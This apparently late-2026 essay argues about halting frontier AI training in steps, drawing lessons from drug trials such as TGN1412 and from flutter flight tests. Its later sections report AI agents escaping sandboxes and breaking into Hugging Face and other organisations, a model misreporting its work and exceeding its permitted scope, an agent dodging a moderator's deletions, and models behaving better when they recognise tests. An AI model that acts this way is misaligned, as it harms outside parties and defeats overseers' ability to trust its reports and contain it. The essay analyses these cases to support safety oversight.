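| 6x | 30x | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| 60x | 300x | 2.9 | 1.5 |

Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with an ability that someone else has already reached, and he included improvements made after pretraining. Progress at the frontier may well be slower. But if a company assumes that algorithms improve 3 times a year when the true figure is 60, it will wait 6.1 months between reviews, and in that time effective compute will grow by a factor of

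300^(6.1/12) ≈ 18

instead of 4. The company makes the estimate itself, and a low one gives it fewer reviews.

The rate of growth could also change suddenly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI could produce an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Halts scheduled from past growth would then come too far apart, because the steps between them would be larger.

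Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026 with one built on safety roadmaps and risk reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, now relies on thresholds for what a model can do.

### How small a step has to be

How far a model's dangerous abilities could advance before the next review matters more than how many times its training computation is multiplied. Quadrupling that computation may improve the model only modestly, whereas most doctors would be alarmed by a fourfold increase in a drug's dose.

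One objection in 2023 was that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, had emerged within a fivefold increase in computation. If reviews came at every fourfold increase, only one, or occasionally two, would fall during a change that fast. At worst, one review would come just after the ability began to appear and the next when it was fully developed. Reviews at every doubling would fall two or three times during the same change. In-context learning wasn't dangerous in itself, but a dangerous ability could emerge as quickly.

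A developer that has correctly forecast its model's results at several reviews in a row has some evidence that its steps are small enough, and more reason to trust its next forecast. This evidence is weakest where abilities appear suddenly, just as a smooth damping trend is least helpful for an aircraft that becomes unstable within a few knots of added airspeed.

The developer can also leave a margin. With fourfold steps, reviewers need to see a warning at no more than a quarter of the effective compute at which the danger begins. Otherwise a model could pass one review and become dangerous before the next. Tests may not be able to give a warning that early. Salvador's rule that safeguards should suit a model more capable than the one predicted would add a second margin.

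Drug trials often take smaller percentage steps as the dose rises. A traditional scheme in cancer trials doubles the first dose, then raises it by 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%. A starting dose of 10 milligrams would rise to about 20, 33, 50, 70 and 93 milligrams. A fixed fourfold rule keeps every step the same size. A developer could switch to steps of 1.5 times after a surprising result, as the flutter team did when it went up by 25 knots instead of 50. But at the growth rates in the table, reviews would then be due every 1.8 months at the slowest and every 26 days at the fastest. At the fastest rate, reviewers who needed a month to study a model would have to hold up training or fall behind.

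### Thresholds for abilities and stages of use

A threshold based on a model's abilities avoids the argument about algorithms, because it applies however the developer achieved those abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published policies of 12 companies. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Meta, for example, said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical risk threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

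OpenAI's framework uses two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plan to release it. In biology, a model reaches Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Only the Critical level could therefore justify halting a run because the model's abilities are dangerous during development. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026 after its Astra model neared the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

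Capability thresholds work best together with compute triggers. The trigger determines when reviewers check the model, and the threshold determines which result should stop the run. In a phase I trial, dose levels set when to check, and dose-limiting toxicities are the results that call for stopping. A model can cross a threshold between tests if there is no compute trigger, and a company with no threshold may test on time but continue training whatever the results.

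A company can also place its steps at the points where more people start using a model. OpenAI, for example, conducts safety reviews before internal use and before release. During research, staff keep the model in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to stop it from affecting anything outside. During internal use, they test its alignment and monitor its behaviour closely. After release, the company also has to guard against misuse by large numbers of people.

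These stages are easier to tell apart than any divisions of the training run, because employees either have access to a model or they don't. They limit exposure, much as a phase I trial does by treating a few people first. But all of training falls within the research stage, and a sandbox can fail, as OpenAI found when its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. Reviews between stages therefore can't replace reviews during a run.

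Internal use also affects the next step, since a capable model can help its developer build a better one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has started with a voluntary wait of 14 days. A waiting period is easier to enforce than a rule based on effective compute because anyone can check the dates, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "significantly more capable".

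The start of a pretraining run is another convenient point to wait. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic moved its next run from November to January to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. This go/no-go decision comes before the run starts, so the company doesn't have to interrupt anything. If a run is very large, though, the developer may also need to stop partway through.

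### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed a series of capability thresholds for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reports that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going beyond each threshold.

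OpenAI wants to track progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, testers give the model text it hasn't trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the logarithms and reverse the sign. The result is the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

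Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, its log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22) / 3 ≈ 0.77, and its perplexity is about 2.15. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a log-perplexity of zero.

In his post of 22 November, Pachocki gave figures for several OpenAI models. The last column of this table converts them into a typical probability for the right token, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

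| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Models that Pachocki expects to have further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

The numbers change little between models with very different abilities. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level, and that he doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour.

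Perplexity has an advantage over effective compute for setting steps. If a better algorithm improves pretraining, the model predicts text better and its perplexity falls, so nobody has to estimate how much computation the algorithm saved. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to computation alone for a similar reason, but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

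The November proposal doesn't give a value for the first threshold or a test that a developer must pass to cross it, and it would need both to be a stop rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first criteria to focus on whether people can monitor a model, but leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

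Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, notes that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal code. Other companies train on different data and test on different text, so if the industry adopted a limit of 0.70, two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of it. Developers would need a common test that none of them had trained on, or a reliable way to convert one company's results into another's.

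Even a common test would miss many of the gains from RL and all of those that Goemans and colleagues describe. OpenAI acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though reasoning models arrived in that period. A perplexity limit therefore needs other evaluations alongside it, as OpenAI intends, and at least some of them should test the model after RL and with good tools.

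Equal steps in perplexity may not be equal steps in ability either. Text is never completely predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows its value. Suppose the floor is 0.60, and the gap between a model and the floor shrinks in proportion to effective compute raised to the power −0.2. (Both numbers are invented.) Going from 0.80 to 0.76 then takes about 3 times the effective compute, while going from 0.70 to 0.66 takes about 13 times. Pachocki also expects smaller falls in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor. Equally spaced thresholds would therefore allow the most capable models the largest gains in ability between thresholds, so a shared standard would have to space the thresholds more closely as perplexity fell.

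## Whether danger shows before the step that causes harm

A halt is useful only if reviewers can predict the effects of the next step from what they see during the halt. An AI developer has test scores and records of what the model did.

A precursor must be measurable and change early enough for someone to act. It also needs a theory that connects it with the failure, or nobody will know which readings should cause alarm. Finally, the thing under test must not alter the reading because someone is testing it. Engineers and doctors seldom worry about this last requirement, since a wing vibrates the same way whether or not anyone is watching the data, but they have had plenty of trouble with the other three.

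### The TGN1412 trial

TGN1412 is an antibody that switches on T cells, a kind of white blood cell, without the second signal they normally need. The company TeGenero hoped to use it to treat rheumatoid arthritis and some blood cancers, because in animals it seemed to multiply the T cells that restrain the immune system.

The animal results gave no obvious reason to stop. Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that monkeys tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, given weekly for four weeks. TeGenero chose a first human dose 500 times smaller, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, and planned to raise it to 0.5, 2 and then 5 milligrams per kilogram. A safety board would have to approve each increase after at least 14 days of observation, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007).

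The drug TGN1412 caused harm at the first dose. On 13 March 2006, staff at a private research unit on the site of a London hospital began infusing eight healthy men at 8 a.m., one every 10 minutes. Six received the drug, the last of them at 9 a.m., and two received a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006) report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody TGN1412* that five of the six developed severe headaches 50 to 90 minutes after their infusions. All six had a cytokine storm, a flood of the chemical messengers that drive inflammation, and within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, though two needed intensive organ support for 8 and 16 days.

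Attarwala writes that the first man was already showing symptoms when the sixth received the drug. The published times are consistent with that, but they leave about 10 minutes for anyone to notice and act. Blood test results took even longer because the staff sent the samples to an outside laboratory. The trial's careful reviews took place between dose levels, two weeks apart, but the team needed one between volunteers.

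Waiting two hours after dosing the first man would probably have confined the injuries to him. But the trial's design placed one placebo at random among the first four men, so he had a one-in-four chance of receiving only salt water, in which case the wait would have revealed nothing. The Royal Statistical Society therefore recommended a justified interval between each volunteer and the next, unless the sponsor can show that the risk is very low.

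There had been a faint warning earlier. Cytokine levels rose moderately in the monkeys, and two of them peaked within about two hours of the first dose. An immunologist writing for TeGenero told the ethics committee that the risk of a cytokine reaction was low but nobody could rule it out. In hindsight the rise was a precursor, but nobody in 2006 had a theory that connected it with organ failure in people.

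*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* says researchers proposed a probable mechanism in 2010. People have memory T cells that release inflammatory cytokines and carry the molecule TGN1412 binds to. The monkeys' corresponding cells lack that molecule, as *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* also explains. Testing a higher dose in the monkeys would therefore not have predicted the human reaction any better.

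A better precursor did exist. In 2007, *"Cytokine storm" in the phase I trial of monoclonal antibody TGN1412* described a laboratory test in which human white blood cells release large amounts of cytokines when exposed to the drug fixed to a surface. The test puts nobody at risk, but scientists devised it only because the accident had shown them what to look for. Under the no-retry argument, nobody would be left to devise such a test after a catastrophe with a superintelligence.

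Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, changed its practice within weeks. From 1 May 2006 it would not approve first human trials of antibodies, or of drugs that act on the immune system in a new way, without outside advice on whether a cytokine storm could recur. It had already approved or was considering six such trials that had not started, and all six sponsors agreed to wait. An expert group under Gordon Duff later recommended more conservative dosing and better access to independent expertise, according to PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials*.

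One way to dose more conservatively is to start below the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, instead of working down from the highest dose that did animals no visible harm. This relies less on animal studies to reveal the danger. According to PharmaTimes' *UK report recommends greater caution at Phase I*, the group had provisionally concluded that the animal studies met the formal requirements but failed to predict a safe dose. Stricter enforcement of those requirements would therefore not have stopped the trial.

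### A wing that broke in five seconds

Tech Briefs describes an April 2001 experiment in which NASA let a small wing break to test several ways of predicting flutter. NASA mounted the wing, made of fibreglass and foam, under an F-15B fighter, and electrical patches shook it at each test point.

At about 10,000 feet, the pilot accelerated slowly from Mach 0.825 to Mach 0.830, or about 3 knots. Within five seconds the wing went from stable to unstable, and roughly 30% of it broke off. The traditional methods could predict the flutter only from speeds close to where it began, while the flutterometer gave a reasonable, slightly cautious prediction from much lower speeds. But small errors in the kind of mathematical model the flutterometer uses can produce large errors in its prediction.

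NASA could learn this because the wing it had built was expendable and made of materials too light to damage the aircraft. To check that a warning sign works, testers have to see the failure it should predict, preferably where it does no harm. AI developers can do something similar by giving a small model a known fault and seeing whether their tests find it, but they then have to assume that faults in a large model would show up the same way.

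### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

AI researchers have also argued about abrupt change. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They collected many examples in which scores stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose sharply.

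In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 10 parts, and a model passes only if it gets all 10 right. If it gets each part right with probability q, independently of the others, it passes with probability q¹⁰. As q rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the pass rate goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%. A researcher who scored each part separately would see steady improvement and could extrapolate it.

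This suggests that developers can sometimes find a precursor by replacing a measure that jumps suddenly with one that rises smoothly. But the danger itself could still rise as abruptly as the all-or-nothing score, because an attack that needs 10 successful steps fails if any one of them goes wrong. Developers should therefore score the steps separately and use those scores to estimate when the whole attack becomes likely.

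Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that some abilities appear once a model's error in predicting text falls below a certain level, even when researchers use smoother scores. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues also trained small models further on a particular task and used the results to predict when larger models would be able to do it without that training. In some cases the predictions worked for models trained with up to four times as much computation. That would reach just as far as the next review for a developer that reviewed its model at every fourfold increase, as Anthropic once planned to.

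But these methods extrapolate scores on existing tests, so they can't predict abilities that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI's chief scientist has said he doesn't know which abilities will appear at the next levels of perplexity.

### A measurement at its limit

Even a well-chosen test works only within a certain range. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate is lower when those attempts count as failures than when they count as successes.

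The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a gap of between four and five doublings. Anthropic estimated that month that time horizons double roughly every four months. At that rate, the uncertainty about this one model equals about a year and a half of progress. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three figures are far above 16 hours.

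Under the flight-test rule on lost telemetry, a developer that treated the time horizon as essential would have had to stop here until METR or someone else had built tasks that were harder to do and harder to cheat on. The cheating spoils the measurement of what the model can do, but it also shows that the model sometimes pursues a high score in ways its testers didn't intend. Reviewers should want to know that before training continues.

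### What a clean result is worth

Suppose the measurement works and a team runs n trials in which nothing goes wrong. If each trial has the same probability p of going wrong, independently of the others, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true rate were higher than the bound, the team would get a clean record less than one time in 20.

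| Trials with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 43 | 6.7% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

For large numbers of trials, the bound is close to 3/n. The first two rows are the group sizes in the 3+3 rule. Even if all three patients in a group stay healthy, the dose could still harm more than half of the people who take it. AI developers have an advantage because they can run a model thousands of times cheaply and without injuring anyone.

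However, the formula works only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions that matter. Trials of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, show what can happen otherwise. In a pilot study that Attarwala describes, 43 patients took it for two or four weeks, and doctors at first saw no sign of liver damage. In the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver toxicity in the thirteenth week. The doctors took every patient off the drug, but it was too late for seven of them, who still developed severe liver damage. Five died, and the other two survived only because they received transplants. The pilot study had provided decent evidence about the risk of four weeks of treatment, but almost none about 13.

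Test conditions can also be too gentle to reveal a danger. According to Kehoe, a test crew in 1986 shook a Transavia PL12/T-400 with control movements and ordinary turbulence and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* mentions a case of flutter at a speed lower than one already flown, so a test point that a crew has passed may not be safe the next time.

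These crews and doctors were unlucky, or tested too little. An AI model may create the difference between test and use itself, by behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r in real use, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction d of tests. Testers then see misbehaviour at the rate r × (1 − d), so after a clean record the bound on r is

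(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / (1 − d).

With 300 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to 10% if the model recognises 90% of the tests (d = 0.9). If it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound.

This calculation still assumes that the model recognises each test independently. If all 300 tests share a feature that marks them as tests, such as an unusual format, the model may recognise all of them or none. If there is even a 5% chance that it recognises them all, the chance of a clean record is at least 5%, however badly the model behaves in real use. The tests then can't support a 95% bound, and running 30,000 more in the same format wouldn't change that.

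### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when it is being evaluated. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models using 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly conversations and coding sessions. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the exchange probably came from a benchmark or from a working product. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation.

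They summarise the results with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that never confused the two would get 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model in each company's family scored highest, so the models companies are now training can probably do better.

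These figures don't show how often a model thinks about being tested when nobody asks. Li and colleagues treat asking directly as a way to measure the most awareness a model can show. That assumes the model answers honestly rather than hiding its awareness with wrong answers, and nobody has tested this assumption.

All the models also tended to rate conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. In one experiment, which model wrote the transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. Models that seem good at spotting tests may therefore be partly reacting to another model's style.

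On some benchmarks, three of the leading models gave answers indicating an evaluation more than 83% of the time on average. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, 300 clean tests would bound its misbehaviour in real use at about 6% instead of 1%. Recognising a test may not change a model's behaviour, however. The best evidence that it can comes from experiments reviewed by Li and colleagues, in which researchers strengthened or suppressed a model's internal signals of test awareness and its safety-related behaviour changed.

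Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This is a particular problem for anyone who wants to halt between checkpoints. If a later checkpoint behaves better than an earlier one, training may have improved the model's conduct or only its ability to recognise tests, and reviewers can't tell which from the scores alone. According to thezvi, OpenAI's September rules for training runs include tracking evaluation awareness and attempts to game tests, which would at least help reviewers know when to distrust an improvement.

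Awareness of a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may take risks that it believes can't hurt anyone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity work before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. AISI cautioned that Astra's awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of its behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures to follow instructions.

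The measured rate of zero for GPT-5.5 comes from a smaller set of tests. If that set contained 20 runs (an invented number), the upper bound on the true rate would be 14%, more than twice the rate measured for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise from Sol to Astra is therefore better evidence of a trend than the rise from GPT-5.5 to Sol.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

Despite these problems, tests still find unsafe behavior, as they did before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model misreported its work, acted without permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

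The tests therefore revealed a fault before the public had the model, and the company gave up a product as a result. This counts against the view that AI systems never give usable warnings. The model also had some opportunity to hide the fault, since it misreported its own actions. Testers can often catch this kind of deception by comparing the model's account with the computer's records.

The fault also has a partial explanation. The new model was less prone to giving up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, and Jain said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Training that rewards persistence could plausibly teach a model to treat a user's limits as another obstacle. If so, developers should expect the fault to return whenever they train for persistence,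 and should test for it then. But OpenAI had not yet investigated the root cause, so this is a hypothesis, well short of the theory engineers have for damping.

The decision is weaker evidence for halts during training. OpenAI made it after training the model, at the gate before release, and planned to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning. Altman described it as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

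The planned repair could also make test results a less reliable warning of danger. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI will use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. If the company trains a model on situations like those in its tests, the model may learn to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the tests. Scores would improve in either case. OpenAI could find out which had happened by keeping some tests, and anything similar to them, out of training and then using those tests to judge the repaired model.

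### From detected faults to undetected ones

Finding one fault shows both that the tests can detect some faults and that the training produces them. Whether this is reassuring depends on what fraction of the faults the tests catch, which two teams can estimate by searching independently.

Suppose one team finds 8 faults in a model and another finds 6, of which 4 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which would make the total about 12. The teams found 10 between them, so about 2 would remain undiscovered.

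Ecologists use the same method to count fish. Its weakness in both settings is that it assumes every fish or fault is equally easy to find. Both teams could miss a fault that appears only when the model doesn't recognise a test, and their agreement about the obvious faults would make the list look nearly complete. An outside team is therefore most useful if it works differently from the developer's own, for example by examining the model's internals or records of its real use.

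OpenAI's experience suggests that one serious incident is a good reason to expect others. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's computers in July, the company acknowledged further cases in which agents had left their test environments. Engadget lists intrusions into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and more than 50 cases in which agents posted users' images on photo-sharing sites. According to Rai, OpenAI has said its review could uncover more. Some of these events might have served as warnings if someone had noticed them at the time.

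Zvi Mowshowitz would count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. These attempts would give reviewers many more warnings than successful ones, with much less harm. But a developer that punished the model for each recorded attempt might teach it to make its attempts harder to see.

A warning also has to come early enough for the people in charge to act on it. On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around its restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. (The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.) Most of the delay came after the alert, unlike in the TGN1412 trial, where the staff gave the drug faster than symptoms could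 appear. A developer can use drills before a run starts to measure how long it takes to respond to an alert, and then give its agents only as much access as it could tolerate them misusing for that long.

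## Who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it

Some warnings come too late and people ignore others, so any programme that proceeds in steps will sometimes take a step it shouldn't. Flight testers and trial investigators can accept some of these mistakes, partly because most of the harm falls on people who agreed to take the risk.

### What volunteers and test crews accept

Investigators normally can't give anyone a drug in a phase I trial without informed consent, a person's free agreement to take part after learning what the trial involves. US regulations require investigators to explain the trial's purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks. They must also tell participants that they can leave at any time without penalty, and they can't ask participants to give up the right to sue for negligence.

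Each participant's right to leave is a small stop authority. Investigators decide whether to offer the next dose, but they can't make anyone take it.

Test crews accept the risk as professionals, though they don't sign a consent form as drug volunteers do, and military pilots serve under orders. Crews choose the work, train for it, review the hazards with the engineers before the flight, and can stop a test themselves. A test pilot usually understands the danger much better than a drug volunteer does.

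Consent in drug trials has well-known weaknesses. Many healthy volunteers take part for the money, and cancer patients often expect a phase I trial to help them even after a doctor explains that its main purpose is to test safety, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. The men in the TGN1412 trial couldn't have weighed the risk of organ failure, because the trial's planners didn't foresee it. They agreed to take a drug whose effects in people were still unknown, and consent to a first trial can't mean much more than that. AI developers are therefore not unusual in being unable to list every danger, but the six men knew they were in a trial and could have refused.

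### Keeping strangers out of range

People on the ground haven't agreed to a test flight, so aviation law protects them by keeping the aircraft away. eCFR's *§ 91.305 Flight test areas* restricts US flight tests to open water and sparsely populated areas with little other air traffic.

US regulators moved test flights away from towns in response to an accident. In January 1957, a new DC-7 airliner on a test flight collided with an Air Force jet over the San Fernando Valley in California, and wreckage fell on a school playground in Pacoima. Three pupils and five of the six men in the two aircraft died.

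Testing aircraft over unpopulated land protects the public even if no precursor warns of a failure, because an aircraft that breaks up for an unforeseen reason still comes down within a limited distance of its flight path.

Most phase I trials don't need to isolate volunteers to protect other people, because a drug stays in the person who takes it, but a live vaccine can spread. When researchers in Belgium first tested two new oral polio vaccines in people in 2017, they housed the 30 volunteers for four weeks in a purpose-built container village at the University of Antwerp to keep the weakened virus from reaching anyone else. The volunteers could accept the risk to themselves but could not consent on behalf of the city's residents.

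US rules for commercial spaceflight set different standards for passengers and the public on the same launch. Passengers may fly on a rocket that the government hasn't certified as safe if the operator explains the risks in writing and they consent. For the public, the FAA limits expected casualties to 0.0001 per launch and the risk to any one person to one in a million.

### The same mistake with different losses

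Let e be the chance that, when the next step is dangerous, the people in charge decide to take it (a wrong "go"), and let N be the average number of people the step harms. The expected loss is then e × N.

Under the 3+3 rule, investigators go up about 17% of the time from a dose that seriously harms half of all patients. Suppose the higher dose harms two of the next three patients. The expected loss is

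0.17 × 2 = 0.34 people,

all of them volunteers.

Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewers at an AI company make the same mistake equally often, and that the dangerous step has a 1% chance of causing an accident that harms 100,000 strangers. The step harms 1,000 people on average, so the expected loss is

0.17 × 1,000 = 170 people.

To get this down to the trial's 0.34, the reviewers could wrongly proceed at no more than about one in 2,900 dangerous steps. Meeting the FAA's limit for a rocket launch would require no more than one in 10 million.

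Investigators can tolerate a crude rule because the next group has only three members, and because they will see any immediate harm before they treat anyone else. An AI developer has no such limit on the number of people at risk if an accident can spread beyond its own computers. This calculation shows that a developer can't defend an error rate by pointing out that drug trials have the same one. It doesn't show that training is too dangerous, because nobody knows the real numbers for AI.

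### Outsiders harmed in 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI evaluation, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. Emily Forlini's Fortune article *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials for Hugging Face's services. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but its staff worked around the clock, rebuilt machines, replaced credentials and advised users to replace theirs. A later summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026), adds that the agents reached five customer datasets and a database, and got into accounts on four other services.

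OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity by agents. The staff on call decided the evaluation could continue, and the attack on Hugging Face began 12 days later. Stopping the evaluation might not have prevented the attack, but the staff were accepting a risk on behalf of companies that didn't know about it.

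OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. At one, Claude took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another incident, malicious software Claude published ran on 15 outside systems, and a security company lost credentials. In the third, Claude compromised a company's online application. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

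In only six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, a model broke into somebody's systems. Running a model so many times helps to measure rare failures, but it also creates more chances for those failures to hurt someone. At the same rate, about 43 of a million similar runs would include a break-in.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet when Claude had been told they weren't. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but not to the company whose database Claude reached.

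OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised agent activity by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The number overstates the damage, because OpenAI also sends a notice when it can't tell whether the information an agent saw was meant to be public. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that Hugging Face is still the most severe case.

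Some of the outsiders were much less able to defend themselves than an AI company. Fortune (2026) reports that agents made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, and that agents exposed a user's access key in a public log at Vanderbilt University. The intrusion into Australia's public health insurance system, through a statistics portal, happened in June, but TechSpot reports that the authorities didn't hear about it until September.

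These incidents show that AI testing can harm people who took no part in it. The known harm consists of exposed data and credentials, misused websites and a lot of extra work, so the incidents are not evidence that a catastrophe is likely. The Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents occurred during evaluations, the kind of test that reviewers might run at a checkpoint. Unlike a blood test in a drug trial, a test of a model's hacking skills can itself cause a break-in. A halt in training therefore protects outsiders only if the developer also contains the tests it runs during the halt.

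### Whether strangers can consent

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects appear only when people use it. In 2016 he proposed 16 conditions for conducting such an experiment responsibly, partly adapted from medical ethics. They include containing the risk, scaling up deliberately and being willing to stop. They also require that the people affected know about the experiment and be able to influence it or leave it, and that a democratically legitimate body approve it.

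Stop authority over training would help with the conditions on scaling and stopping, but it wouldn't by itself inform anyone or let them leave. The organisations Anthropic contacted learned about the experiment only after it was over. A moderator on a German programming wiki that OpenAI's agents were using as a message board tried to end the experiment by deleting their pages in alphabetical order. TechSpot reports that one agent responded by making a backup page whose name began with ZZZ.

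A developer could reply that training happens in a laboratory, before anyone introduces the technology into society. That would be a good reply for a sealed run, but since July developers have had to show that their runs are sealed.

On a stricter view, nobody may expose someone else to a risk of serious harm without that person's consent. This explains why the deaths at Pacoima seem worse than the loss of a crew that knew the danger. It would also forbid frontier training that carried any such risk to the public, because a developer can't ask eight billion people and one refusal would rule the training out. But it would forbid driving too, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them.

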